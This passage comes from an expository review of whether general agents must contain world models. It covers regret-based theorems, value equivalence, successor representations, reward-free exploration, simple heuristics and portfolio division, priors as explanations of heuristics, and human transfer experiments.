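With ten lotteries, the typical error (the square root of this figure) is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, but can be as high as 0.11 if its average regret is only 0.005. Regret must be very low to guarantee precise estimates, because small misjudgements do little harm. An agent that mistook a probability of 59.8% for 64% would still make all ten choices correctly.

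The lotteries also show what the immediate goals in Richens and colleagues' second theorem lacked. Those goals made the agent compare its actions only with each other, which gave the observer no scale for measuring probabilities. A lottery with a known chance provides a scale, as do repeated pushes on the same door and ticket prices. A series of bets against lotteries reveals a probability even when each bet concerns a single step, so the agent doesn't have to look far ahead.

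### From the policy to the agent

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the information in its policy. A printed table like the one for the coin could give the right first action for every goal in their proof. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 100 tries for each, the table would need about 200,000 entries. The agent would also need directions for getting back to each state.

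Such a table would be wasteful, though, because the answers for any one transition change only once as k rises. The agent could store the 2,000 switching points instead. These points are the transition probabilities, rounded to about the nearest hundredth, so the most compact version of this shortcut is a model.

The number of goals up to a given depth grows doubly exponentially with that depth, so a table of answers becomes impractical for an agent that has to handle them all. A general agent of limited size therefore very likely computes its answers from something reusable. But this argument, like the last step of Wentworth's proof, relies on limited storage, and the theorems about regret don't involve storage.

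Another limitation is that the proofs use goals designed to reveal what the agent knows, such as making a door open at most three times in ten. People would rarely ask a robot to do that. They might ask it to reach the next room, which only requires knowing whether the door or the corridor is the better route. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small number of either-or goals and that other sets of goals would probably work as well, but nobody has shown that the instructions people ordinarily give form such a set. Good performance on everyday tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of a world model than the title *General agents contain world models* suggests.

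*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes that in both the 2024 and 2025 results, the agent receives an explicit statement of its goal or of the change in its environment, and the observer recovers the model by varying that statement. An agent with only its own experience to go on would have to carry the same information in its memory, so a theorem about such an agent would have to be about memory.

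Even a perfect score on all of these goals would leave some causal questions open. Nayebi's example amounts to two buttons, each of which lights a lamp half of the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss determines whether the lamp will light, whichever button you press. In the other, the toss determines which button will work. If you press the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first version, but not in the second.

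No record of presses can distinguish the two machines, because each press comes with a new toss and nobody can press both buttons on the same toss. An agent can therefore use either machine perfectly without knowing the answer. Similarly, a doctor who knows exactly how often patients recover with and without a drug could choose the best treatment for each new patient, but still not know whether the last one would have recovered anyway.

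## Models that cover only part of the world

The agents in the theorems so far must handle every bet, or every goal up to some depth, while a thermostat handles a single task. Most agents fall in between. A delivery robot may get a new address every day, but it will never need to know about the paintings on the walls it passes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly enough to include such cases, as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that helps an agent understand, predict or decide. A full model and a shortcut are then the ends of a scale, and an agent's place on it depends on the questions it may later have to answer.

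### Models that give the same values

In reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to collect rewards, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. A planner can calculate values by repeating one step:

value of a state = reward now + γ · average value of the next state.

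*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines equivalence between models relative to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent if the Bellman update gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets. This update adds the expected immediate reward under a policy to the discounted expected value of the function at the next state. A planner that uses only these policies and functions can swap one model for the other without changing its plans.

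Suppose a robot works in a building with an office and a loading dock, and a lamp that is on or off at random each minute. When the robot heads for the dock, it gets there 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in the office. A simplified model has the right chances for the robot's movements but treats the lamp as if it never changed. If the robot heads for the dock from the office while the lamp is off, the possibilities are:

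| Next state | True chance | Chance in the simplified model | Value if only the room matters | Value if only the lamp matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, lamp on | 40% | 0% | 10 | 1 |
| Dock, lamp off | 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| Office, lamp on | 10% | 0% | 6 | 1 |
| Office, lamp off | 10% | 20% | 6 | 0 |

If only the room matters, the next state is worth 9.2 on average in both models, so the robot loses nothing by using the simplified model, even though that model is wrong about half of the world. But if someone starts rewarding the robot for being in a lit room, the true average is 0.5 and the simplified model gives zero. The simplified model would also fail if the robot needed light to find the dock, because the lamp would then affect the value of being in each room.

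We can count how much of the world a model must capture to be right about a given set of functions. The earlier world with 20 states and 5 actions takes 1,900 numbers to describe. One value function places 100 constraints on those numbers, because the model must give the right average for each action in each state. Nineteen sufficiently different functions determine all 1,900. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains.

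An agent with a fixed reward never needs most of those functions. If only the dock gives reward, no policy can make the lamp valuable. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that a model give the right value for each policy. Many different models can do this for every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real world. Only deterministic policies need testing, but leaving out even one is risky because it might be the only optimal policy, and a model that undervalued it could lead the agent to choose another.

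This matters most when an agent can't hold a full model. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues limited the size of the models that agents could learn in simulated tasks, such as moving between four rooms or balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents fitted their models to predict the next state, and others to get the averages of certain functions right. The second group generally earned more reward, especially with the smallest models. Grimm and colleagues also use value equivalence to explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given their rules. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, but the model isn't trained to reproduce the board or the screen.

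### A table of future visits

A model that is right for every policy under one reward can be useless under another. The successor representation has the opposite strength, since it works for every reward under one policy. It is a table M whose entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. The value of a state is then

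V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′), summed over the states s′,

where r(s′) is the reward in s′. If T contains the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, the table is M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, with one term for each future step. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent with this table can recalculate its values immediately after any change in the rewards.

For example, suppose an agent carries goods from home over a bridge to a market, where they sell for 10. It could also sell them at home for 5. If γ is 0.9, the table is:

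| Starting from | Visits to home | Visits to the bridge | Visits to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Market | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The trip to the market is worth 0.81 · 10 = 8.1, so the agent goes. If it learns that the market price has dropped to 4, it recalculates the trip's value as 0.81 · 4 = 3.24 and sells at home instead.

Suppose the price stays at 10 but the road beyond the bridge closes. The agent discovers this on a day when it starts at the bridge, and it changes the bridge's row to (0, 1, 0). The home row still contains 0.81 visits to the market, so the next time the agent is at home, it values the trip at 8.1 and sets out for a market it can't reach. The table below compares this agent with one that stores only the value of setting out and one that stores where each step leads.

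| What the agent stores | Value of setting out after the price drops to 4 | Value of setting out after the road closes |
|---|---|---|
| The old value of setting out | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected future visits | 3.24 | 8.1 |
| Where each step leads, and the rewards | 3.24 | 0 |

The agent with the table of visits can correct the home row by walking to the bridge again, because the home row should equal one visit to home plus 0.9 times the bridge row.

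The agent makes this mistake despite having enough information. Before the road closed, anyone could have worked out the whole route from the table, because T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But the table, like the counter in the tiger problem, stores information in a form that suits only some changes.

The table also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose a side road leads from the bridge to a village the agent never visits. The table's row for home has a zero for the village, so even a price of 100 there adds nothing to the value of setting out.

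### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

In 2017 the neuroscientist Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people show the same pattern. Participants learned that two starting points each led through a middle state to an end state, and that one end gave a larger reward. They then practised from the middle states only. In one condition the researchers had swapped the rewards at the two ends, and in another they had swapped the connections from the middle states to the ends. Either change made the previously worse starting point the better one. When participants returned to the starting points, they revised their preference more after the reward swap than after the connection swap.

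Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, extended this test to ten states and 520 people. Half of the participants were high-risk drinkers, and half of each group looked for drinks in a virtual bar while the others looked for cash in a virtual apartment. In each condition, participants had 24 trials to learn which of four paths gave the largest reward. They then had nine trials that started partway along a path, followed by five choices from the beginning.

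In the apartment experiment, the 130 low-risk drinkers' odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,200 times as high after the reward changed as after the route changed. This ratio comes from a statistical model of individual people, so the difference in the group's averages was less extreme. After the route changed, these participants switched about as rarely as in a control condition where the best path stayed the same.

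One result doesn't fit the standard successor representation. When a large reward appeared in a place that participants had almost never reached from the start, they adapted as well as they did to other changed rewards. The agent in the example would have ignored it, as it ignored the village. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store the visits they would make if they wandered at random, which would give every reachable place some weight. They did not preregister this explanation. People may instead have a full map but update its routes more slowly than its rewards.

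The random-wandering table fitted the choices somewhat better. Participants also answered faster after a changed route than after a changed reward (529 milliseconds against 576), which would be unexpected if they were working out a new path. Musial and colleagues favour the table but can't rule out the slow map. Someone who fails to adapt to a new route may therefore have a complete model that is out of date.

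### How much experience an agent needs

The range of tasks an agent might face also affects how much it must explore. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores a world without rewards. It learns the rewards only after it can no longer explore, and must then find a good policy from its records. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies a similar agent that must prepare for N tasks. This agent never learns the exact rewards for those tasks and only receives samples of them for the steps it has already taken.

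The table gives the number of episodes these agents need. The world has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the policy's total reward must be within ε of the best possible.

| What the agent must prepare for | Episodes that any method needs | Episodes that suffice | Effect of ten times as many states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, which it knows from the start | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² | 10 times as many |
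| N tasks, with samples of their rewards | log(N) · H²SA/ε² | log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² | 10 times as many |
| Any reward, which it later learns exactly | H²S²A/ε² | H⁵S²A/ε² | 100 times as many |

These formulas leave out constant factors, and the ones for sufficient episodes also leave out some logarithms and terms that matter little when ε is small. The lower bound for any reward holds if there are at least two actions, ε is at most the smaller of ¼ and H/48, S exceeds a constant times log A, and H exceeds a constant times log S. It applies even if the agent only has to succeed half the time.

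The extra factor of S arises because someone can choose the reward to exploit the agent's errors. Suppose an action leads to one of 20 rooms with equal probability, and the agent tries it 1,000 times. If ten particular rooms pay $1, the agent's estimate of the average payment will typically be off by about 1.3 cents. But if someone looks at the agent's data and puts the money in exactly the rooms whose probabilities it has overestimated, the error is about 5.5 cents. Reducing it to 1.3 cents would take about 19 times as many tries. An agent that must be ready for any reward needs these extra tries for each action in each state, so the total grows with S².

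Preparing for a long list of tasks is much easier, because the number of episodes required depends on the logarithm of the number of tasks, N. Going from a thousand tasks to a million at most doubles the number of episodes that suffice. If the agent will learn each reward exactly, the requirement stops growing when log N is about as large as the number of states, S, because the agent is then ready for every reward. For 20 states, ignoring constants, that happens at about 500 million rewards. If the agent only has samples of the rewards, the requirement keeps growing, because with enough tasks some of the samples will be misleading.

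Zhang and colleagues' method stores a record of its exploration rather than transition probabilities. It goes through that record again for each task, like an agent that keeps all 100 coin flips until it hears the price.

Even an agent that must be ready for any reward can ignore some states. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, a reward there can hardly affect the average total reward. Jin and colleagues' method therefore concentrates on states the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching.

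Later work has shown which parts of these bounds are essential. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) considers worlds where the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, and measures ε as a share of the greatest possible total reward. About S²A/ε² episodes then suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, so longer episodes hardly increase the number needed. The S² factor remains because the world is assumed to have no structure that the agent can use. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) covers worlds where the transition probabilities are a linear function of d features that the agent already knows. The number of episodes needed then grows with d², whether or not the agent knows its reward in advance.

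### Choosing what to learn

So far, someone else has decided which questions the agent must be able to answer, but an agent with little time or capacity may have to decide for itself. Suppose you are visiting a city with 1,000 restaurants for a week. If each is equally likely to be the best, finding the best one takes about 10 bits of information. Finding a random one of the top 100 takes only about 3.3 bits, which you might manage before you leave.

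Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, give an agent a way to make this choice. The agent keeps a posterior over possible environments and picks the rule for choosing actions that maximises

expected utility − λ · I(environment; action),

where λ is the penalty for each unit of information. This is the trade-off between reward and information again, but here it also guides exploration. In the published version, Arumugam and colleagues call the thing the agent sets out to learn its learning target. An agent that explores as if it could find the best action may waste its time on information that would only have helped if it had succeeded. One with a more modest target can look for information that helps it reach that target.

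In a simulation in the 2023 version, the agent chose between three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and was unsure about each. When the penalty on using information was low, it chose each action with about the probability it gave to that action being the best. As the penalty rose, it stopped choosing the worst action and then the middle one, until it always chose the action with the highest expected reward. At very high penalties it chose at random. This isn't optimal under the formula, because always choosing the third action also uses no information and has a higher expected reward. The random choices probably arise because the algorithm starts with equal probabilities for every action and stops before it has moved far from them.

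### Models for a family of questions

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, defines what a model needs to contain in terms of a family of queries. The "task closure" is the smallest set of variables an agent needs to answer those queries, up to some future time, in the situations it actually meets. For example, one number is enough to say where a swinging pendulum is now, but predicting its position in half a second also requires its velocity. In the building with the lamp, asking whether the lamp will be on in an hour adds no variables to the closure, because the lamp's present state doesn't help predict the answer.

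Vakalis also tested how the predictions a neural network has to make affect what it stores. The network learned to reconstruct images that depended on four hidden variables and a much more conspicuous distraction. It also had to predict between one and four independent combinations of the hidden variables. The number of hidden variables that a simple probe could recover from the network's internal state matched the number of combinations it had to predict. Giving a single prediction more weight in training didn't make a second variable recoverable.

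The questions used in training don't fully determine what a network stores, though. When all four variables were visible in every observation, networks stored all four even without extra predictions, because reconstruction required them. In another experiment, a network didn't store a variable it could have worked out from past observations. Storing it would have improved the network's score on predicting the next observation by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis trained the same kind of network to predict that variable directly, the network could learn to store it, although one of the two training runs succeeded only after she gave this prediction ten times the weight. These were small artificial worlds with known variables, so the exact match between predictions and stored variables may not hold elsewhere.

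## When the world is too poorly known to model

Most of the agents discussed so far knew the relevant probabilities or had time to learn them. People often have neither advantage, and simple rules can then do surprisingly well. For example, retail managers often count a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report that this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information. Results like this are the strongest challenge to the idea that demanding problems require models. If they are typical, agents may do best without a model on the most complicated problems.

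### Small and large worlds

Savage's axioms imply that anyone who obeys them acts as if they were a Bayesian, but he didn't think anyone could apply them to life as a whole. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first requires people to list everything that might ever happen to them and choose a plan for their whole lives. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. He applied his theory to "small worlds", in which a person ignores most of the differences between possible states and lists only those that seem to matter. He admitted he had no general rule for deciding which differences to ignore.

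The bets on the coin are a small world because the agent can list every possible bias and every price. If someone might swap the coin halfway through, that list is incomplete, and an agent that never considered this has no prior probability of a swap to update.

The economist Ken Binmore made this contrast central to his book *Rational Decisions* (2009). On his reading of Savage, people reach consistent beliefs by imagining every observation they might make, asking what they would think after each, and revising any judgements that conflict. This is possible only in a small world, because in a large one, such as a national economy, some observations will be ones nobody imagined. Binmore concludes that Bayesian decision theory has no special authority there. In later work, Gigerenzer argues that probabilities suit roulette and lotteries, but that simple rules often work better in large worlds.

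Wentworth's theorem compares an agent's memory with the posterior over a known set of states, so it doesn't apply where nobody can list the states. Icard points out that an observer can assess an agent using probabilities that are not the agent's own. That helps when the observer knows more than the agent, but in a large world the observer may not be able to list the states either.

### Bias and variance

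Even in a small world, an agent may have too little data to estimate what it needs. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics. If we average over all the samples a method might have learned from,

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

Error here means squared error. Bias is the difference between the method's average prediction and the truth, variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is what no method could predict. We call θ the coin's chance of heads here to avoid confusion with this kind of bias.

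Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.6, and two people estimate it after ten flips. The first uses the share of heads, which is right on average and so has no bias, but its variance is 0.6 · 0.4/10 = 0.024. The second ignores the flips and always answers ½, which has no variance but a squared bias of (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The second person's expected squared error is therefore less than half the first's. The two methods are equally accurate at 24 flips, and beyond that the share of heads is better. But if the chance of heads were 0.9, always answering ½ would have a squared error of 0.16, and the share of heads would be better after a single flip.

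Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials can bend more often, so they fitted the sampled days more closely. However, polynomials of degree four predicted other days best. Those of higher degree did worse because they overfitted, meaning they also followed the random variation in the sample.

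### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance between a high average return and a low variance. To use his method with 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, whereas dividing the money equally requires no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising rules on seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), *1/N*, gives the details. In the main tests, each rule used the previous 120 months of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, and the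 120-month window then moved forward. For one set of data on sectors of the American stock market, the monthly Sharpe ratios were:

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Markowitz's rule, using the averages and covariances of the whole period in hindsight | 0.38 |
| Equal division | 0.19 |
| Markowitz's rule, using estimates from the previous 120 months | 0.08 |

The estimated rule does badly because small errors in its inputs can produce huge errors in the portfolio. In an example from the draft, two assets both have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between their returns. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an investor estimates the first asset's average return as 9%, the rule recommends putting 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first.

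How much data would be enough? If the investor already knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the averages, the estimated rule has a higher expected utility than equal division when

months of data > N / (S² − E²),

where N is the number of assets, S is the best possible Sharpe ratio and E is the ratio for equal division. With values based on the American stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, an investor with 25 assets needs 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. That is more than 250 years. Fifty assets require twice as long, and having to estimate the covariances adds to both figures.

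These numbers are so large partly because equal division already achieves 80% of the best possible Sharpe ratio in this example, so the investor needs very precise estimates to improve on it. With S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, the same formula gives only 208 months. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that if one common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out, equal division approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows. With many assets, an investor in such a market would gain almost nothing from knowing every average and covariance.

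Equal division can beat Markowitz's rule even when every possible outcome is known, so this result is not evidence about large worlds in Savage's sense. DeMiguel and colleagues also simulated a market with a single factor, bell-shaped returns and no crises or structural changes. With 25 assets, Markowitz's rule still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division after 6,000 months of data, because the investor had to estimate the market's parameters.

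The finding that no rule was consistently better is also weaker than it may sound. Several rules had higher Sharpe ratios than equal division on some data, but often not by enough to rule out chance. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no rule was consistently better, but the original rules had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal division in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in the original study. If all the rules had been equally good, chance would have produced about seven such results at the 10% significance level they used. They suggest that the optimising rules benefited from more volatile markets. These rules also did better than equal division more often when they used all past data instead of the last 120 months.

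### Deciding on one good reason

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. The person checks the cues in order of how often each has been right when it favoured one side. They pick the city favoured by the first cue that distinguishes the two, and ignore the remaining cues. Tallying, an even simpler rule, gives all the cues equal weight and picks the city that more of them favour.

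Gigerenzer and Brighton review a test of both rules on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers compared the rules with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each cue, by fitting each method to half of the data and testing it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better than either rule, but both rules predicted the second half better on average. Take-the-best required looking up only 2.4 cues per question, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

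A more elaborate version of take-the-best recalculates how good each remaining cue is, given the cues it has already used. It can fit past data better than the simple version because it accounts for overlap between cues, but it predicted worse on the city question. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built two artificial environments in which the simple version was unbiased. The simple version did better than the elaborate one in the first environment and worse in the second, and nearly all of the difference came from variance. Ignoring the overlap can therefore make predictions worse even when the simple rule has no bias.

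In some cases take-the-best is exactly optimal. Suppose three cues for choosing between cities A and B are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time when they favour a city, and their errors are independent. A Bayesian starts with even odds on A and multiplies them by 9 if the first cue favours A, by 7/3 if the second does and by 3/2 if the third does, or divides by the same number if the cue favours B. The two weaker cues together change the odds by a factor of at most 3.5, so they can never outweigh the first. If the first cue favours A and the others favour B, the odds in favour of A are 9/3.5, a probability of 72%. The Bayesian picks A, as take-the-best does. If the first cue were right only 75% of the time, the odds would be 3/3.5 and the Bayesian would pick B.

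But the two agents match only on this one task. When all three cues favour A, the Bayesian assigns a 97% probability to A being larger. If someone offers a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if A is larger, the Bayesian buys it at 97% and refuses it at 72%. Take-the-best stops at the first cue in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. All the tests on the 20 data sets involved judging which of two things ranked higher. They show that a shortcut can beat an estimated model on that kind of question, but they don't include the rich set of tasks that the argument for a posterior requires.

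### Can a Bayesian overfit?

A Bayesian can object that neither regression nor Markowitz's basic rule is properly Bayesian, because both rely too heavily on the sample. A Bayesian would combine the sample with a prior, and a strong prior makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the data.

For the coin, using a prior centred on ½ is like adding imaginary flips, half of them heads, to the real record. With ten imaginary flips, the estimate after k heads in ten real flips is (k + 5)/20. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for priors of different strengths.

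| Imaginary flips in the prior | Typical error if the chance of heads is 0.6 | Typical error if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the share of heads) | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.206 |
| 24 | 0.084 | 0.284 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.364 |
| Infinitely many (always ½) | 0.100 | 0.400 |

Ignoring the flips amounts to having an infinitely strong prior. When the chance of heads is 0.6, ignoring them does better than using the flips alone, but a moderately strong prior does better than either.

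Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove a similar result for tallying. Their Bayesian knows which direction each cue points and has a prior that pulls the cues' weights towards zero. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink but also become more equal. The choice between options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so in the limit the Bayesian counts the cues favouring each option. The complete class theorem already implied that a rule that can't be improved on is the Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules, but Parpart and colleagues identify the prior for tallying.

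For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a different prior, which suppresses the overlap between cues. This derivation is less complete, because the prior makes the weights match the ones take-the-best uses, but the researchers separately add the instruction to follow only the strongest cue. The same model with a different instruction gives tallying. The extreme prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but not why it stops after one cue.

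Parpart and colleagues tested priors of many strengths on the same 20 data sets, with training samples of 10, 20 and, where there were enough data, 115 comparisons. Priors of intermediate strength beat the simple rules on every data set. In a separate analysis of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100. The same 22 houses appeared in both the training and test pairs, which may have helped regression. Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is rarely if ever best, and that simple rules succeed because they approximate a good prior.

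This is a good answer to the claim that less information is better in itself, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a prior before seeing the results. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by looking at performance on the test questions, and the last column of the coin table shows the effect a badly chosen prior can have. The investment data provide a harder test, because some of the 14 rules were Bayesian methods designed to deal with errors in the estimates, yet they lacked a suitable prior to prevent overfitting. One of them pulled the estimated average returns towards a common value. In the draft, it had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division on all but one of the data sets in the results table, and its advantage on that one could have been due to chance. DeMiguel and colleagues explain that the pull was too weak.

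An agent may also be able to hold only a few distinct beliefs. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) studies agents that divide the possible posteriors into regions and treat every posterior in a region as one representative belief. A finer division adds detail to this imperfect model but can make particular choices worse, even when the agent has plenty of data. Suppose one agent treats every probability of 50% or more as 75%, while another treats those from 50% to 80% as 55% and higher ones as 90%. If the evidence supports a probability of 70% and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents, the first agent correctly buys it, but the second refuses despite its finer division.

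Choosing a simple rule poses the same difficulty as choosing a prior, because it requires knowing that take-the-best suits one environment and tallying another. Gigerenzer and Brighton list ten rules that people use and admit that nobody fully understands how the mind selects among them. Natural selection or a designer may have made the choice in advance. An agent that chooses for itself needs information about its environment, but not necessarily much, since specifying one of ten rules takes at most about 3.3 bits.

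### When representing the world pays

In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), the philosopher Armin Schulz examines why some animals evolved to make decisions using representations. An animal without them needs a separate reaction for each situation it can perceive. An animal with them can store less, because it can work out a reaction from a few facts and rules, but this is slower and takes attention. Schulz argues that representations are better when many different situations call for related responses and the animal has time to think, and that fixed reactions are better when speed matters or the animal needs only a few of them.

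Suppose an animal can detect a predator by any of ten signs, and the best escape depends on which of eight places the animal is in. Without an internal representation of the predator, the animal needs 80 reactions, one for each combination of sign and place. If it can represent "predator nearby", it needs only ten links from signs to that state and eight from places to escapes.

Schulz's argument is about the resources needed to store and adjust reactions, but the example also matters for learning from little data. If the animal has 160 encounters, spread evenly, it experiences each of the 80 combinations only twice. If it learns about signs and places separately, it gets 16 experiences of each sign and 20 of each place. Its estimates then vary much less, provided the best escape doesn't depend on the sign. Here the model is less flexible than the list of reactions. The trade-off between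 bias and variance is therefore a reason to limit what an agent tries to learn, and a structured model can do that as well as a simple rule can.

### Two reasons to use a shortcut

An agent may use a shortcut because its problem requires little information, or because getting the information is impractical. We can tell which reason applies by asking how much the agent would gain from being told the missing facts. A simple thermostat that already keeps a room comfortable would gain nothing from a weather forecast, but knowing a coin's true chance of heads would greatly help the person who always estimates it as ½. Both reasons apply in part to equal division. In the American stock market example, an investor who knew the true averages and covariances could raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.12 to 0.15, but would need centuries of data to estimate them well enough.

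The thesis that an agent can do without a model when its tasks require little information covers only the first reason for not using one. Even if the thesis is true, an agent with demanding tasks may be unable to get the information it needs, and a model estimated from poor data may not beat a simple rule.

Poor data also don't refute the thesis, because Wentworth's theorem is about what an agent must retain from the evidence it has. An agent that has seen fewer flips of a coin has less to remember, even if it faces the same bets. After ten flips there are only 11 possible counts of heads, so an agent with a known prior needs at most 3.46 bits of memory for all possible bets on the coin. After 100 flips, the limit for the same bets is 6.66 bits.

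## Testing whether a good performer has a model

An agent can make the same choices on cases it has practised whether it uses a posterior, a list of learned responses or a counter set to the right number. Testing it on more of those cases can't show which one it uses. An experimenter has to change something about the task and see what the agent does before it has had time to learn from the results.

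A Bayesian's choices depend on the prior, the likelihood (the chance of each observation in each state) and the utilities. An agent that stores these separately can replace one and keep the other two. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has seen 54 heads in 100 flips. The ticket is worth 55/102 of a dollar, or 53.9 cents, so the agent refuses it at 55 cents. Each of these pieces of news should make it buy:

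| News after the last flip | What changes | Price | What the ticket is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has lowered the price | Payoff | 50 cents | 53.9 cents |
| Before the agent arrived, the same coin gave 70 heads in 100 flips | Prior | 55 cents | 61.9 cents |
| Whoever recorded the flips misread one in five at random | Likelihood | 55 cents | 56.5 cents |

In the last row, worse data make the ticket more valuable because misreadings pull the recorded share of heads towards one half. If the coin's chance of heads is θ, the record shows heads with probability 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ), or 0.2 + 0.6θ, so 54 recorded heads suggest that θ is about 0.57.

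The counter set to 56 heads refuses in all three cases. A counter that could learn might find a better setting after enough wins and losses, so the agent's first few choices after the news matter most.

### A stored prior or a list of responses

Psychologists had found that people perform close to ideally in many tasks that involve seeing and reaching. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, called near-ideal performance a weak test of whether people use Bayesian decision theory internally. They showed that a process that barely resembles the theory can combine visual cues almost perfectly. They proposed testing instead whether people can transfer what they have learned to a new task in a familiar setting, or to a familiar task in a new setting, without further learning.

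Sato and Kording ran such a test in 2014. People guessed where a hidden target was from an uncertain cue, and could also learn from feedback where targets tended to be. After 400 trials with precise and vague cues, the researchers changed how widely the targets were spread. For the next 200 trials, people saw only one type of cue. When the other type returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than before. They had never practised with that type of cue under the new spread, so they couldn't have been relying on a list with one learned response for each combination of cue and spread.

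The effect is harder to find in more complicated tasks. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asked people to find a hidden octopus. A white octopus hid around one point on the screen and a black one around another, and one of the two roamed more widely. On most trials, eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a clue to its position, and its colour showed which octopus it was. The best guess is between the octopus's usual spot and the centre of the dots. The share of the distance to move towards the dots is

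w = σ² / (σ² + d²/8),

where σ is the standard deviation of the hiding places and d is that of the dots. For the octopus that roamed more widely, σ was 2.5% of the screen's width. The best weight is then 85% when d is 3%, and 58% when d is 6%.

Twenty-six people practised for 900 trials with dots at 0.6% and 3%, and then the researchers introduced dots at 6%. The participants gave the new dots slightly less weight than the 3% ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. They didn't reduce the weight further over the next two blocks of trials, though they still received feedback. This counts against full Bayesian transfer, but it would also be unexpected if they were building up a list of responses, which should have improved with practice.

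These people knew the priors. On trials without dots, their guesses had a typical spread of 1.4% of the screen's width for one octopus and 2.5% for the other, almost the same as the spread of the real hiding places. But they used this knowledge too little when the dots changed. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new people that one octopus tended to stay in one area while the other moved quite a bit. This group gave the new dots significantly less weight than the familiar ones, but still much more than was optimal.

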